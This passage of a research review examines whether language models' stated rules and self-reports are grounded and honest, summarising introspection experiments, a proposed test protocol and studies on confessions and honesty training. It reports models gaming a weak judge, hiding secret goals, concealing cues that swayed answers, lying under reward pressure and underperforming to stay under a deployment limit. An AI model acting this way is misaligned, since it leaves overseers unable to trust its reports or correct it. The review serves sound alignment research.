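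When asked for an edit that would change the answer, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such edit, they usually gave one that was too small to work. They didn't try to predict their own answers to the edited case while reasoning, and prompting them to do so made almost no difference. If asked for such an edit in the lizard task, a model that labels by animal words but states its rule as "lizard" might propose replacing "lizard" with "horse". Running the edited string would show that the stated rule was wrong, because the label wouldn't change.

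### Comparing the model with an outsider

A model's temperature is a setting that controls how random its word choices are. After writing a sentence, a model can sometimes state its temperature correctly. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes tests in which a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the prompt and the sentence estimated the temperature just as well. The first model was apparently judging its text, as any reader could, rather than introspecting.

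Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a test that seemed to require a model to examine its own internal activity. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to that activity and shown that the model could learn to predict the groups from examples. Singh and colleagues matched the model's accuracy with a simple classifier that used only the words of each sentence. They also tried a related version of the task in which the groups no longer followed the sentences' meaning, and the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common group.

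Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, gave the outsider much better information. They asked models about properties of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter of the word they would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should reply "u". They didn't ask for the answer itself because a model could give that just by completing the sentence. They trained one model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour and a second model, the outsider, on the same number of records of the first model's behaviour. Neither model could reason in writing before replying.

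On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time, even though GPT-4o is generally more capable. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. When one model predicted the other, its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 records.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training on questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Guo and colleagues later found that explanations also tracked changes in behaviour. Memorised records of the old behaviour can't explain this tracking.

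Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reports the requested property of that answer. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review, since they can't compose a whole review without writing it. Such a prediction would be based on the answer the model worked out, but it covers only one input.

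Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model could, without introspecting, predict itself better than another model can predict it, because the two may differ in their training data and tendencies. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, and similar models predict each other well. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better and attributes this to access to their own learned concepts, but doesn't think it shows awareness of their own processing.

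*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* provides evidence for both sides. In one task, models learned to describe what kind of text activates a given internal direction, such as "city names" for one that responds to Tokyo and Paris. On Llama 3.1 8B's directions, Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, but the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0. The older model did just as well, so the advantage belongs to the Llama family rather than to Llama 3.1 8B itself. Every model also received the direction as an input, so they differed in how well they could interpret it, not in whether they had access to it.

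In another of the paper's tasks, which is closer to stating a reason, the explainer must say how a model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Later work by Guo and colleagues also does this. The table compares each model's predictions about itself with the predictions an outside model, trained on the same records, makes about it.

| Task and model predicted | Predicts itself | Outsider predicts it |
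|---|---|---|
| Property of a short answer, Llama 3.1 70B (Binder and colleagues) | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Property of a short answer, GPT-4o (Binder and colleagues) | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Whether hints or follow-up questions sway it, Llama 3.1 70B (Binder and colleagues) | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Effect of removing a hint, Qwen3-8B (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*) | 83.4% | 58.1% |
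| Effect of altering internal activity, Qwen3-8B (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*) | 64.0% | 54.1% |

The outsider for Qwen3-8B was Llama 3.1 8B. With an instruction-tuned version of the same pair, Karvonen and colleagues found no own-model advantage on edits to ordinary conversations. They are unsure why, but suggest two possible explanations. The effect may be fragile, which would fit Binder and colleagues' failure to find it for hints. Or ordinary conversations may be so varied that both models were still learning how the target generally behaves, in which case an advantage would appear only with more data.

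The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the results on describing internal directions, where the own-model advantage was especially large with little data. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached 71% of its final score and Qwen only 35%. But that task is very different, so this evidence isn't conclusive. The length of the replies, discussed earlier, could explain the conflict between the two studies of Qwen and Llama, but it would be a less convincing explanation of the hints in *Looking Inward* if the answers there were short. The obvious experiment is to keep the models and the amount of data fixed and vary only the length of the answers. Until someone runs it, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) seems about right to conclude that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

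A tie with an outsider shows that the rule could be inferred from the records, but the model may still be reporting the rule it used. A woman who says she is hungry is reporting her hunger, even if a colleague who saw her skip lunch could have said it for her. Likewise, a model that labels examples by the rule "lizard" and bases its report on that process will tie with an outsider, because anyone would guess "lizard". The comparison is therefore informative only if the rule is hard to guess.

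The outsiders in these experiments also had tens of thousands of records to learn from. A company that has just started using a model has none, so an accurate statement from the model is useful even if a well-informed outsider could have produced the same one.

Predicting its own behavior better than an outside observer can doesn't prove that a model introspects. Singh and colleagues note that a language model uses its hidden states for everything it does, including judging whether a review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. For them, introspection requires the model to represent its own states as states. Grounding is a weaker condition, but showing that a statement is grounded still requires evidence about the process that produced it.

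### Comparing the machinery behind choices and reports

Atkinson and colleagues looked for such evidence using Plunkett and colleagues' method. They trained adapters for Qwen3 models on the choices of 100 fictional characters with random preferences, but never trained the models to report a preference. They then asked the models for the preferences in separate conversations.

The largest model, with 32 billion weights, learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. The table shows correlations for two copies saved during the same training run.

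| Copy | Choices match the intended preferences | Reports match the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early (checkpoint 1,000) | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late (checkpoint 3,000) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became faithful. In the models with four and eight billion weights, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, which the researchers can't fully explain. The early copy of the large model may have had more usable information than its score reflects. The models produced all these scores without reasoning in writing. When the researchers let the models reason in writing, the reports stayed comparatively faithful throughout training.

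The researchers switched off the adapter layer by layer to find out what had changed between the two copies. The late copy's preferences were five or six layers earlier in the network than the other copy's. A transformer processes text in a fixed order of layers, so information that appears too late may not reach the part of the network that puts preferences into words. The researchers tested this on the model with 14 billion weights, which has 40 layers and couldn't report faithfully after ordinary training. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more faithful, while training only later layers left them at or below chance. This is good evidence that the location of a preference affects whether the model can report it, and it suggests a way to improve reports without training the model on any.

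Sceptics of the original experiment pointed out that an accurate report could still come from a separately stored description. Atkinson and colleagues therefore asked whether the same parts of the model produce the choices and the reports. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, with each adapter learning one new character. Both adapters in a pair learned from the same data, but one was attached to the early copy and the other to the late copy. They kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well, the early one reported badly (below 0.3) and the late one reported well (above 0.9).

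They compared the parts using attribution patching, a method for estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an output:

1. Turn the small adapter up from zero to full strength in several steps, with the rest of the model unchanged.
2. At each step, estimate how much each part of the adapter moves the model's output towards its final value.
3. Do this once for choices and once for reports, which gives two lists of scores.
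4. Compute the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated.

For example, suppose an adapter has three parts, which score (4, 1, 0) for choices. If they score (3, 2, 0) for reports, the similarity is

(4×3 + 1×2 + 0×0) ÷ (√17 × √13) ≈ 0.94.

If they score (0, 1, 4) for reports, it is only 1 ÷ 17, or about 0.06, because different parts contribute the most.

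The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. Layer 38 was the most important for reports in both groups. For choices, the most important layer was 38 in the faithful adapters and 49 in the unfaithful ones.

Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also tested the overlap directly. They switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its effect on the other task this recovered. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share.

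The comparison is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because every faithful adapter is on the late copy and every unfaithful one is on the early copy. The 64 adapters therefore compare two stages of a single training run, and anything else that changed between those stages could have affected the similarity. The researchers avoided this problem in one check, which compared the 100 characters within the early copy alone. The model described its preferences slightly better for characters with more overlap, but the correlation was only 0.20, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero.

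The scores also overlap too much to judge individual models. Atkinson and colleagues regard high similarity as sufficient evidence of a faithful report in their setting, but low similarity as only weak evidence against one. They suggest that a faithful adapter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but ungrounded. In Google's Gemma 4, they again found that a faithful model stored its preferences in earlier layers, but this time faithful reports didn't lag behind good choices.

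All of this concerns simple preferences with five weights, stored in adapters. A rule learned from a prompt adds no new parameters, so researchers would need to compare attention heads or activations. They may also find less overlap, since Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the heads that make a model apply a rule can differ from the heads that help it name the rule.

### Changing the state and asking again

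Shared parts suggest that a statement is grounded, but the direct test is to change the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, did this with very simple states, such as how strongly one neuron responds to a given word. They fine-tuned small models to report these values. One test used the values that the text naturally produced. In the other, the researchers overwrote the value while the model was running and checked whether the report changed to match.

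After ordinary fine-tuning, models reported natural values accurately, but when the researchers overwrote values in the later layers, the reports were usually no better than chance. The text determines the natural value, so a model can learn to predict the value from the text without reading the value itself. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. A model that rereads the lizard strings and correctly answers "lizard" is doing much the same thing.

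Their remedy was to overwrite values during training too, and to minimise

total loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on overwritten values) + β × (drift penalty),

where w and β set the balance. The trained models reported overwritten values much better and natural values slightly better, with larger gains on unfamiliar text such as Bengali. The skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers that were missing from the training. Grounded reports of this kind are therefore possible, but accuracy on natural cases is poor evidence of them, and a developer who wants them probably has to train for them directly.

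An intervention can mislead in the other direction if the model merely notices that something is odd. Singh and colleagues asked four open models to distinguish tampering with their activations from prompts that pushed them towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in both cases. In the lizard task, the statement therefore has to change to the rule that the altered labels now follow, rather than just change after the intervention.

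### A protocol for the lizard task

Suppose a model sees the four labelled strings, and a researcher wants to know whether its stated rule is a genuine report. The five tests below are ordered from least to most demanding.

**Separating probes.** The researcher has the model label many new strings on which the candidate rules disagree, each in a fresh copy of the prompt so that earlier labels can't influence later ones. Suppose it labels the horse string True and the frozen string False, and does the same with other animals and other words containing a z. Its labels then follow the animal rule, so if it states "lizard", the statement is unfaithful, and the remaining tests can only show where the error came from.

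**Altered or hidden examples.** The researcher changes "lizard" to "rabbit" in the second example and keeps its label True, which should make any reader give up rules based on "lizard" or the letter z. If the probes show that the model's labels stay the same, but its stated rule switches from "lizard" to "contains an animal word", the statement came from the examples and not from the process behind the labels.

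A researcher with access to the model's internals can also prevent the model from attending to the four strings when it processes the question about the rule. The model would then have only what it computed while labelling one new string, which should be True under all three rules. If the model can still state its rule, it isn't rereading the examples. A failure would be less informative, because the signal for a task may be present only just before an answer.

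**A swapped answer.** After the model labels the horse string True, the researcher changes the label to False and asks for the rule. The Brown project's version of this test couldn't distinguish justification from fresh inference. It would help to present the False as the model's own answer in half the runs and as somebody else's label in the other half. The False should affect the stated rule equally in both conditions if the model is fitting a rule to all the labels, but more strongly in the first if the model is defending its answer.

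In one test, a different model gets the same prompt, including any labels the first model has already given, and has to state the first model's rule. The researcher repeats this over many tasks whose examples fit several rules, and scores both models' statements against the first model's labels on the probes. Only tasks in which the first model follows a less obvious rule can distinguish a genuine report from a rationalization.

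One test changes the model's internal activity but not its prompt. The researcher writes a second prompt whose examples fit only the letter z rule, then copies the activity behind the model's labels on that prompt into a run on the original four strings. If the transfer works, the model now labels the frozen string True and the horse string False. The researcher then asks for the rule without showing the model these new labels. As a control, the researcher injects the idea of the letter z in a way that doesn't affect the labels. If the stated rule changes then too, the injected idea is probably affecting the text directly.

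Choosing the transferred rule at random makes guessing easy to detect. With three candidate rules for each of ten tasks, a model that doesn't use its altered state will name the right rule about a third of the time. The chance that it gets at least eight out of ten right is about 0.3%.

The table shows what to expect if the model labels by animal words. In the rationalization column, the model makes up a rule to suit the last label it gave.

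| Test | Genuine report | Fresh inference | Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating probes | "Animal word", which predicts the labels | The rule a reader would choose, often "lizard", which fails on the horse string | A rule that fits the last label but may fail on the next |
| "Lizard" becomes "rabbit" in an example, labels stay the same | Statement stays the same | Statement may switch from "lizard" to "animal word" | Statement mostly stays the same, because the answer it defends hasn't changed |
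| Horse label swapped to False | Still "animal word", perhaps with a remark that the label is wrong | Changes equally often whoever gave the label | Changes more often when the label appears to be the model's own |
| Outside model | Model does better on less obvious rules | About a tie, unless the model's guesses share its labelling habits | About a tie, or the model does worse |
| Letter z rule transferred internally, visible text unchanged | Labels and statement both switch to the letter z | Labels switch, statement doesn't | Labels switch, statement doesn't |

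No single test is enough. The internal intervention separates a genuine report from the other two sources but can't distinguish those two from each other, so the researcher also needs the swapped answer. Real models may also combine sources, for example by rereading the examples and then adjusting the rule to suit their last answer. The researcher should therefore compare how often the statement changes in each condition rather than classify a model from a single reply.

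Researchers can do most of the protocol if they can run the model and edit the conversation. Outsiders can't perform the internal intervention on a closed model, so for the leading commercial models, the developer or someone it gives access to would have to do it. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because it may have changed one label without changing the rule, as the Brown project's patches may have done. Before treating an unchanged statement as evidence against grounding, the researcher should check that the intervention changes the labels on many different strings in the way the transferred rule predicts.

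## Whether accurate reports become honest ones

The tests in this protocol can show that a model's statement and its labels come from the same process, but not what the model will write when a different answer would benefit it. A model that can report its rule accurately may still misreport it, just as a person who knows why they turned down an invitation may give a false excuse.

### Able to report and willing to report

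Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the speaker considers most likely to be true, even if it turns out to be false. Applied to stated rules, a report is honest if it says what the model represents as true of its behaviour. An honest report can still be unfaithful if the model is wrong about itself. It can also be ungrounded if the model works out a rule from the visible examples and takes that to be the rule it uses.

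Suppose a company shows a model twenty labelled job applications and has it sort new ones. The model favours applicants from expensive postcodes, but when asked for its rule, it says it looks for relevant experience. It may have no representation of its preference for postcodes, and may have reread the twenty applications and concluded that experience explains the labels. Its answer would then be sincere but mistaken. Or it may represent the postcode rule accurately, and would state it if the question were worded differently, but says experience because that sounds better. The company gets the same answer in both cases. Practice in describing rules could help the model in the first case, but in the second it already has that skill, and might only learn to make its false answers more convincing.

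A false statement can also be neither a sincere mistake nor a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it by reflex, with no view about whether it is true. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

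Models don't seem to become more honest just because they know more. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured accuracy and honesty separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Many leading models of the time lied under pressure. Those models are now old, but the result shows that a model can be accurate without being honest.

### From rules that developers can check to rules they can't

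A developer can check a rule about five-word strings by running the model on more strings. It is much harder to check what a model was aiming for over hours of work on an open-ended task. The case for training on easy rules is that honesty learned there will carry over:

1. Training on checkable rules teaches a model to state the rule it follows.
2. The skill carries over to rules that were not in the training.
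3. The model keeps using the skill when a different answer would earn more reward.
4. Therefore the model will also report honestly on rules that nobody can check.

Introspection adapters and counterfactual training give the first two premises some support, though transfer to new kinds of behaviour was inconsistent. The premise about reward needs separate evidence. If the true answer was always the best-rewarded one in training, the model's behaviour there can't show what it does when a different answer would be rewarded more.

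Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this point, replacing the human simulator from the vault example with any model that predicts its evaluator's verdicts. They show that in suitable environments, a capable enough model with enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. But if the evaluator makes mistakes anywhere outside the training data, a training method that has no preference among equally capable models may produce one that simulates the evaluator. And if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the maximum reward is dishonest.

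The word "impossibility" in the title refers to a guarantee, so how often training produces a simulator is a question for experiments.

### When another answer pays better

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the conflict between honesty and reward in a setting simple enough for arithmetic. A model sees a short program and can answer CORRECT, which pays b without any check. Or it can answer BUGGY and give an input on which the program fails, which pays r if a checker confirms the failure. On a buggy program, CORRECT is a bluff that always pays. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, the honest answer pays better on average when

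p × r ÷ b > 1.

The researchers measured p before reinforcement learning and trained models on both sides of this line in seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run that started above the line ended with honesty collapsed. Honesty did collapse in runs that started well below it, but some runs that started just below it recovered because practice raised the model's success rate in time. On the logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still identify the truth after honesty had collapsed, so the model still contained the information it had stopped reporting.

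Stated rules can have the same reward structure. Suppose a judge always accepts "relevant experience" but confirms a true report of the postcode rule only 60% of the time, because confirming it takes many test applications. If both answers earn the same reward when accepted, the model earns more on average by saying "relevant experience". To favour the true report, its reward would have to be more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as large. But when Bottman and Oblomkov set the ratio at 3, their two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Heavily rewarding embarrassing admissions may likewise lead a model to admit to things it never did.

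Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its rewards. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned each on invented documents. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, or the reverse. They then gave the model a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

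A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier copy broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. An auditor who tested the late copy only when it believed honesty was rewarded would have seen a fairly honest model. Keeping a promise isn't the same as describing a rule, and models that the public uses do get safety training. Still, these results are the most direct evidence against simply assuming the premise about reward.

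### Training models to admit what they did

One response is to remove the conflict by rewarding honesty separately from the main answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, when a system message requests it after the main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

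On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI gives no matching average for false confessions in its announcement, though it attributes most errors to genuine confusion.

One experiment used a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge, so its real performance on the task fell. Its confessions could have fooled the judge too, but they became more accurate until the model admitted nearly every failure.

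Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by the effort involved. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, trying to trick the grader earns more reward on average. In the confession, however, the model can simply point to the trick, and honesty earns the most reward on average as long as the judge accepts that account more than half the time.

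The explanation works well for faults that are easy to see once somebody points them out, such as a wrong word count. With subtler faults, a model can score better by staying silent. If the judge would overlook a fault 98% of the time but misunderstand an honest account of it 10% of the time, the model gets full marks more often by not mentioning it. A preference for certain postcodes, spread thinly over thousands of decisions, seems closer to this case than to a wrong word count.

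Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a later, improved round of training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because it already rarely claimed to have misbehaved. When it had misbehaved, it became more likely to name the instruction it had broken, except in a test where the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. In that test, the trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay under the limit, which is the kind of reason a stated rule is supposed to give.

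*Verbalization fine-tuning*, described by Turpin, Arditi and colleagues in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), trains a model to acknowledge cues that influence its answers before reinforcement learning rewards it for following them. The researchers found questions on which a planted cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but went unmentioned in its reasoning. They had another model edit the reasoning to acknowledge the cue, then fine-tuned Llama on the edited version. This stage used two kinds of cue, including a black square beside the suggested option. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers whenever a cue pointed to them, and added five more kinds of cue.

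For comparison, they gave one copy of Llama no preparation and trained another to reason as if the cue weren't there. The table shows results for the five kinds of cue that weren't in the preparation. "Undetected" is the share of all responses that followed the cue without admitting it.

| Preparation | Admits the cue when swayed: before / after reinforcement learning | Undetected: before / after |
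|---|---|---|
| None | 8% / 11% | 9% / 88% |
| Reasoning as if there were no cue | 4% / 1% | 2.5% / 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% / 94% | 6% / 6% |

A developer who tested the three models before reinforcement learning would have picked the second because it looked cleanest, but it turned out to be the worst. Its training had taught it what reasoning uninfluenced by cues looks like, and it kept writing such reasoning even after it had learned to follow every cue.

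Before reinforcement learning, the verbalizing model falsely cited a cue in only 3% to 4% of the answers that the cue hadn't changed. By the end, it mentioned the cue almost every time. That was accurate in this experiment, because the cue by then determined nearly every answer, but the same habit would make a model's reports unreliable elsewhere. The admissions also became less informative, and mostly stopped mentioning the answer the model would have given without the cue.

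The reward in this experiment depended only on the final answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had used the cue. Turpin and colleagues warn against penalising such admissions to stop the cheating, because Baker and colleagues had found that enough of this pressure teaches a model to hide its cheating. The result shows that a habit of admission can survive a strong reward for cheating, but not that it would survive a reward for concealment.

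In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short, harmless conversations. In each one, the model answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct, which it was in half of them. The researchers call this self-report fine-tuning. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights at the user's expense, and told it to keep the goal confidential.

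The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret goal. The trained model almost always admitted it when it had one, and falsely claimed one in at most 1% of the cases without one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals detected with the share of admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions brought out 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. This is an unusually clean test of willingness to report a secret goal, because the goal was written in the prompt and the model needed no insight into itself to report it.

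In one variation, Li and colleagues collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten. It usually gave the same wrong answer, so it presumably believed it. The effect on secret goals mostly disappeared when they trained the model to judge its answers by the facts, but much of it came back when they trained the model to judge them by its own mistaken beliefs. This bears directly on the definition of honesty, because the model seems to have carried over a tendency to say what it believes.

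Part of the effect may have come from the model becoming less obedient. The order to keep the secret was a system instruction, and training cut the model's general obedience to system instructions from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. They also note that their results may not extend to goals that a model acquired in training and can't put into words, as is usual with learned rules. An instruction to conceal is also weaker than a reward for concealing.

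Later work addresses some of these problems and reveals others. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains honest reporting into a separate adapter that is switched off while the model does its ordinary work, so the honesty training can't alter that work. In *AuditBench* (2026), models with hidden behaviours confessed less often after being trained not to confess. Even a detailed confession may be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted behaviour produced a detailed, sinister confession about maximising engagement and collecting data, and the details depended largely on the question.

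### Explanations that people believe

Training that improves the wording of explanations could do harm even if it doesn't change the model's behaviour. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights to explain their answers on three classification tasks. The explanations largely agreed with human judgement about what mattered, but didn't fully or accurately reflect how the models had decided. The models also proposed edits that were supposed to change their answers, but some of these edits didn't, so they often needed checking. Randl and colleagues solved this by sampling many edits and running the model on each one to find those that worked.

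Plausible explanations can mislead. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and its user double-checks any answer whose explanation looks odd. If six of the ten wrong answers come with odd explanations, the user misses four errors. If training then makes the explanations more plausible, so that only one of the ten looks odd, the user misses nine, although the model is as accurate as before. The user now has less warning of errors and probably trusts the model more.

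How often this happens with real users is an open question. Randl and colleagues measured how plausible and how faithful the explanations were, but not how much people trusted them. The people in Wu's experiment who defended choices they had never made give some reason for concern, since they missed most of the swaps in front of them. Li is hopeful about such training in an essay on introspective interpretability, but lists its usefulness to ordinary users among the unsolved problems and suggests testing whether explanations improve decisions in medicine or law. A good test would count separately how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong, because an explanation that raises both equally only makes the model more persuasive.

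### Paying for accuracy alone

If a judge rewards reasons that sound acceptable, a model that uses postcodes learns to cite experience instead. A good remedy is to reward only accuracy, judged against the model's measured behaviour. Counterfactual training shows that this is practicable for some behaviours, though it requires a lot of work from the developer.

The developer has to repeat the measurements as training changes the model. The test cases also have to be ones where the acceptable rule and the rule the model actually uses give different answers. Li gives the example of the words "Paris is the capital of". Anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the", so a model can get that right without knowing anything about itself. For the job applications, the developer would need experienced applicants from cheap postcodes and inexperienced ones from expensive postcodes.

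The reward must also penalize false admissions, so the training has to include many models and cases with nothing to confess. It must also be separate from the task reward, as in OpenAI's work on confessions. Otherwise, a model that admits to a bad rule may lose more reward for having the rule than it gains for admitting it.

Where behaviour is impractical to measure, a developer might use a lie detector to supply the reward. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a detector can produce either honesty or better evasion. It produced honesty when the detector caught a high share of lies and the training kept the model close to its original behaviour, among other conditions. Current detectors fall far short of that standard. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that revealed a hidden belief in their chain of thought and denied it in their answers. Detectors that relied on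 internal activity or word probabilities had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, where 0.5 is guessing. A judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were readable there. Detectors also miss lies of omission. Researchers writing for Anthropic's alignment blog observe that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. For example, the statement "I look for relevant experience" may be true of a model that also looks at postcodes.

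Even a perfect measure of accuracy doesn't quite measure honesty. If a model sorts by postcode but believes it sorts by experience, rewarding it for answering "postcodes" teaches it to say something it doesn't yet believe. It may come to believe it, in which case the training has improved its self-knowledge. But it may only learn that "postcodes" is the answer that gets rewarded. In the experiment by Li, Phuong and Tan, training a model to contradict its own beliefs removed most of the honesty that would otherwise have carried over. This suggests starting with rules that the model demonstrably knows it is following, and adding harder ones as its self-knowledge improves.
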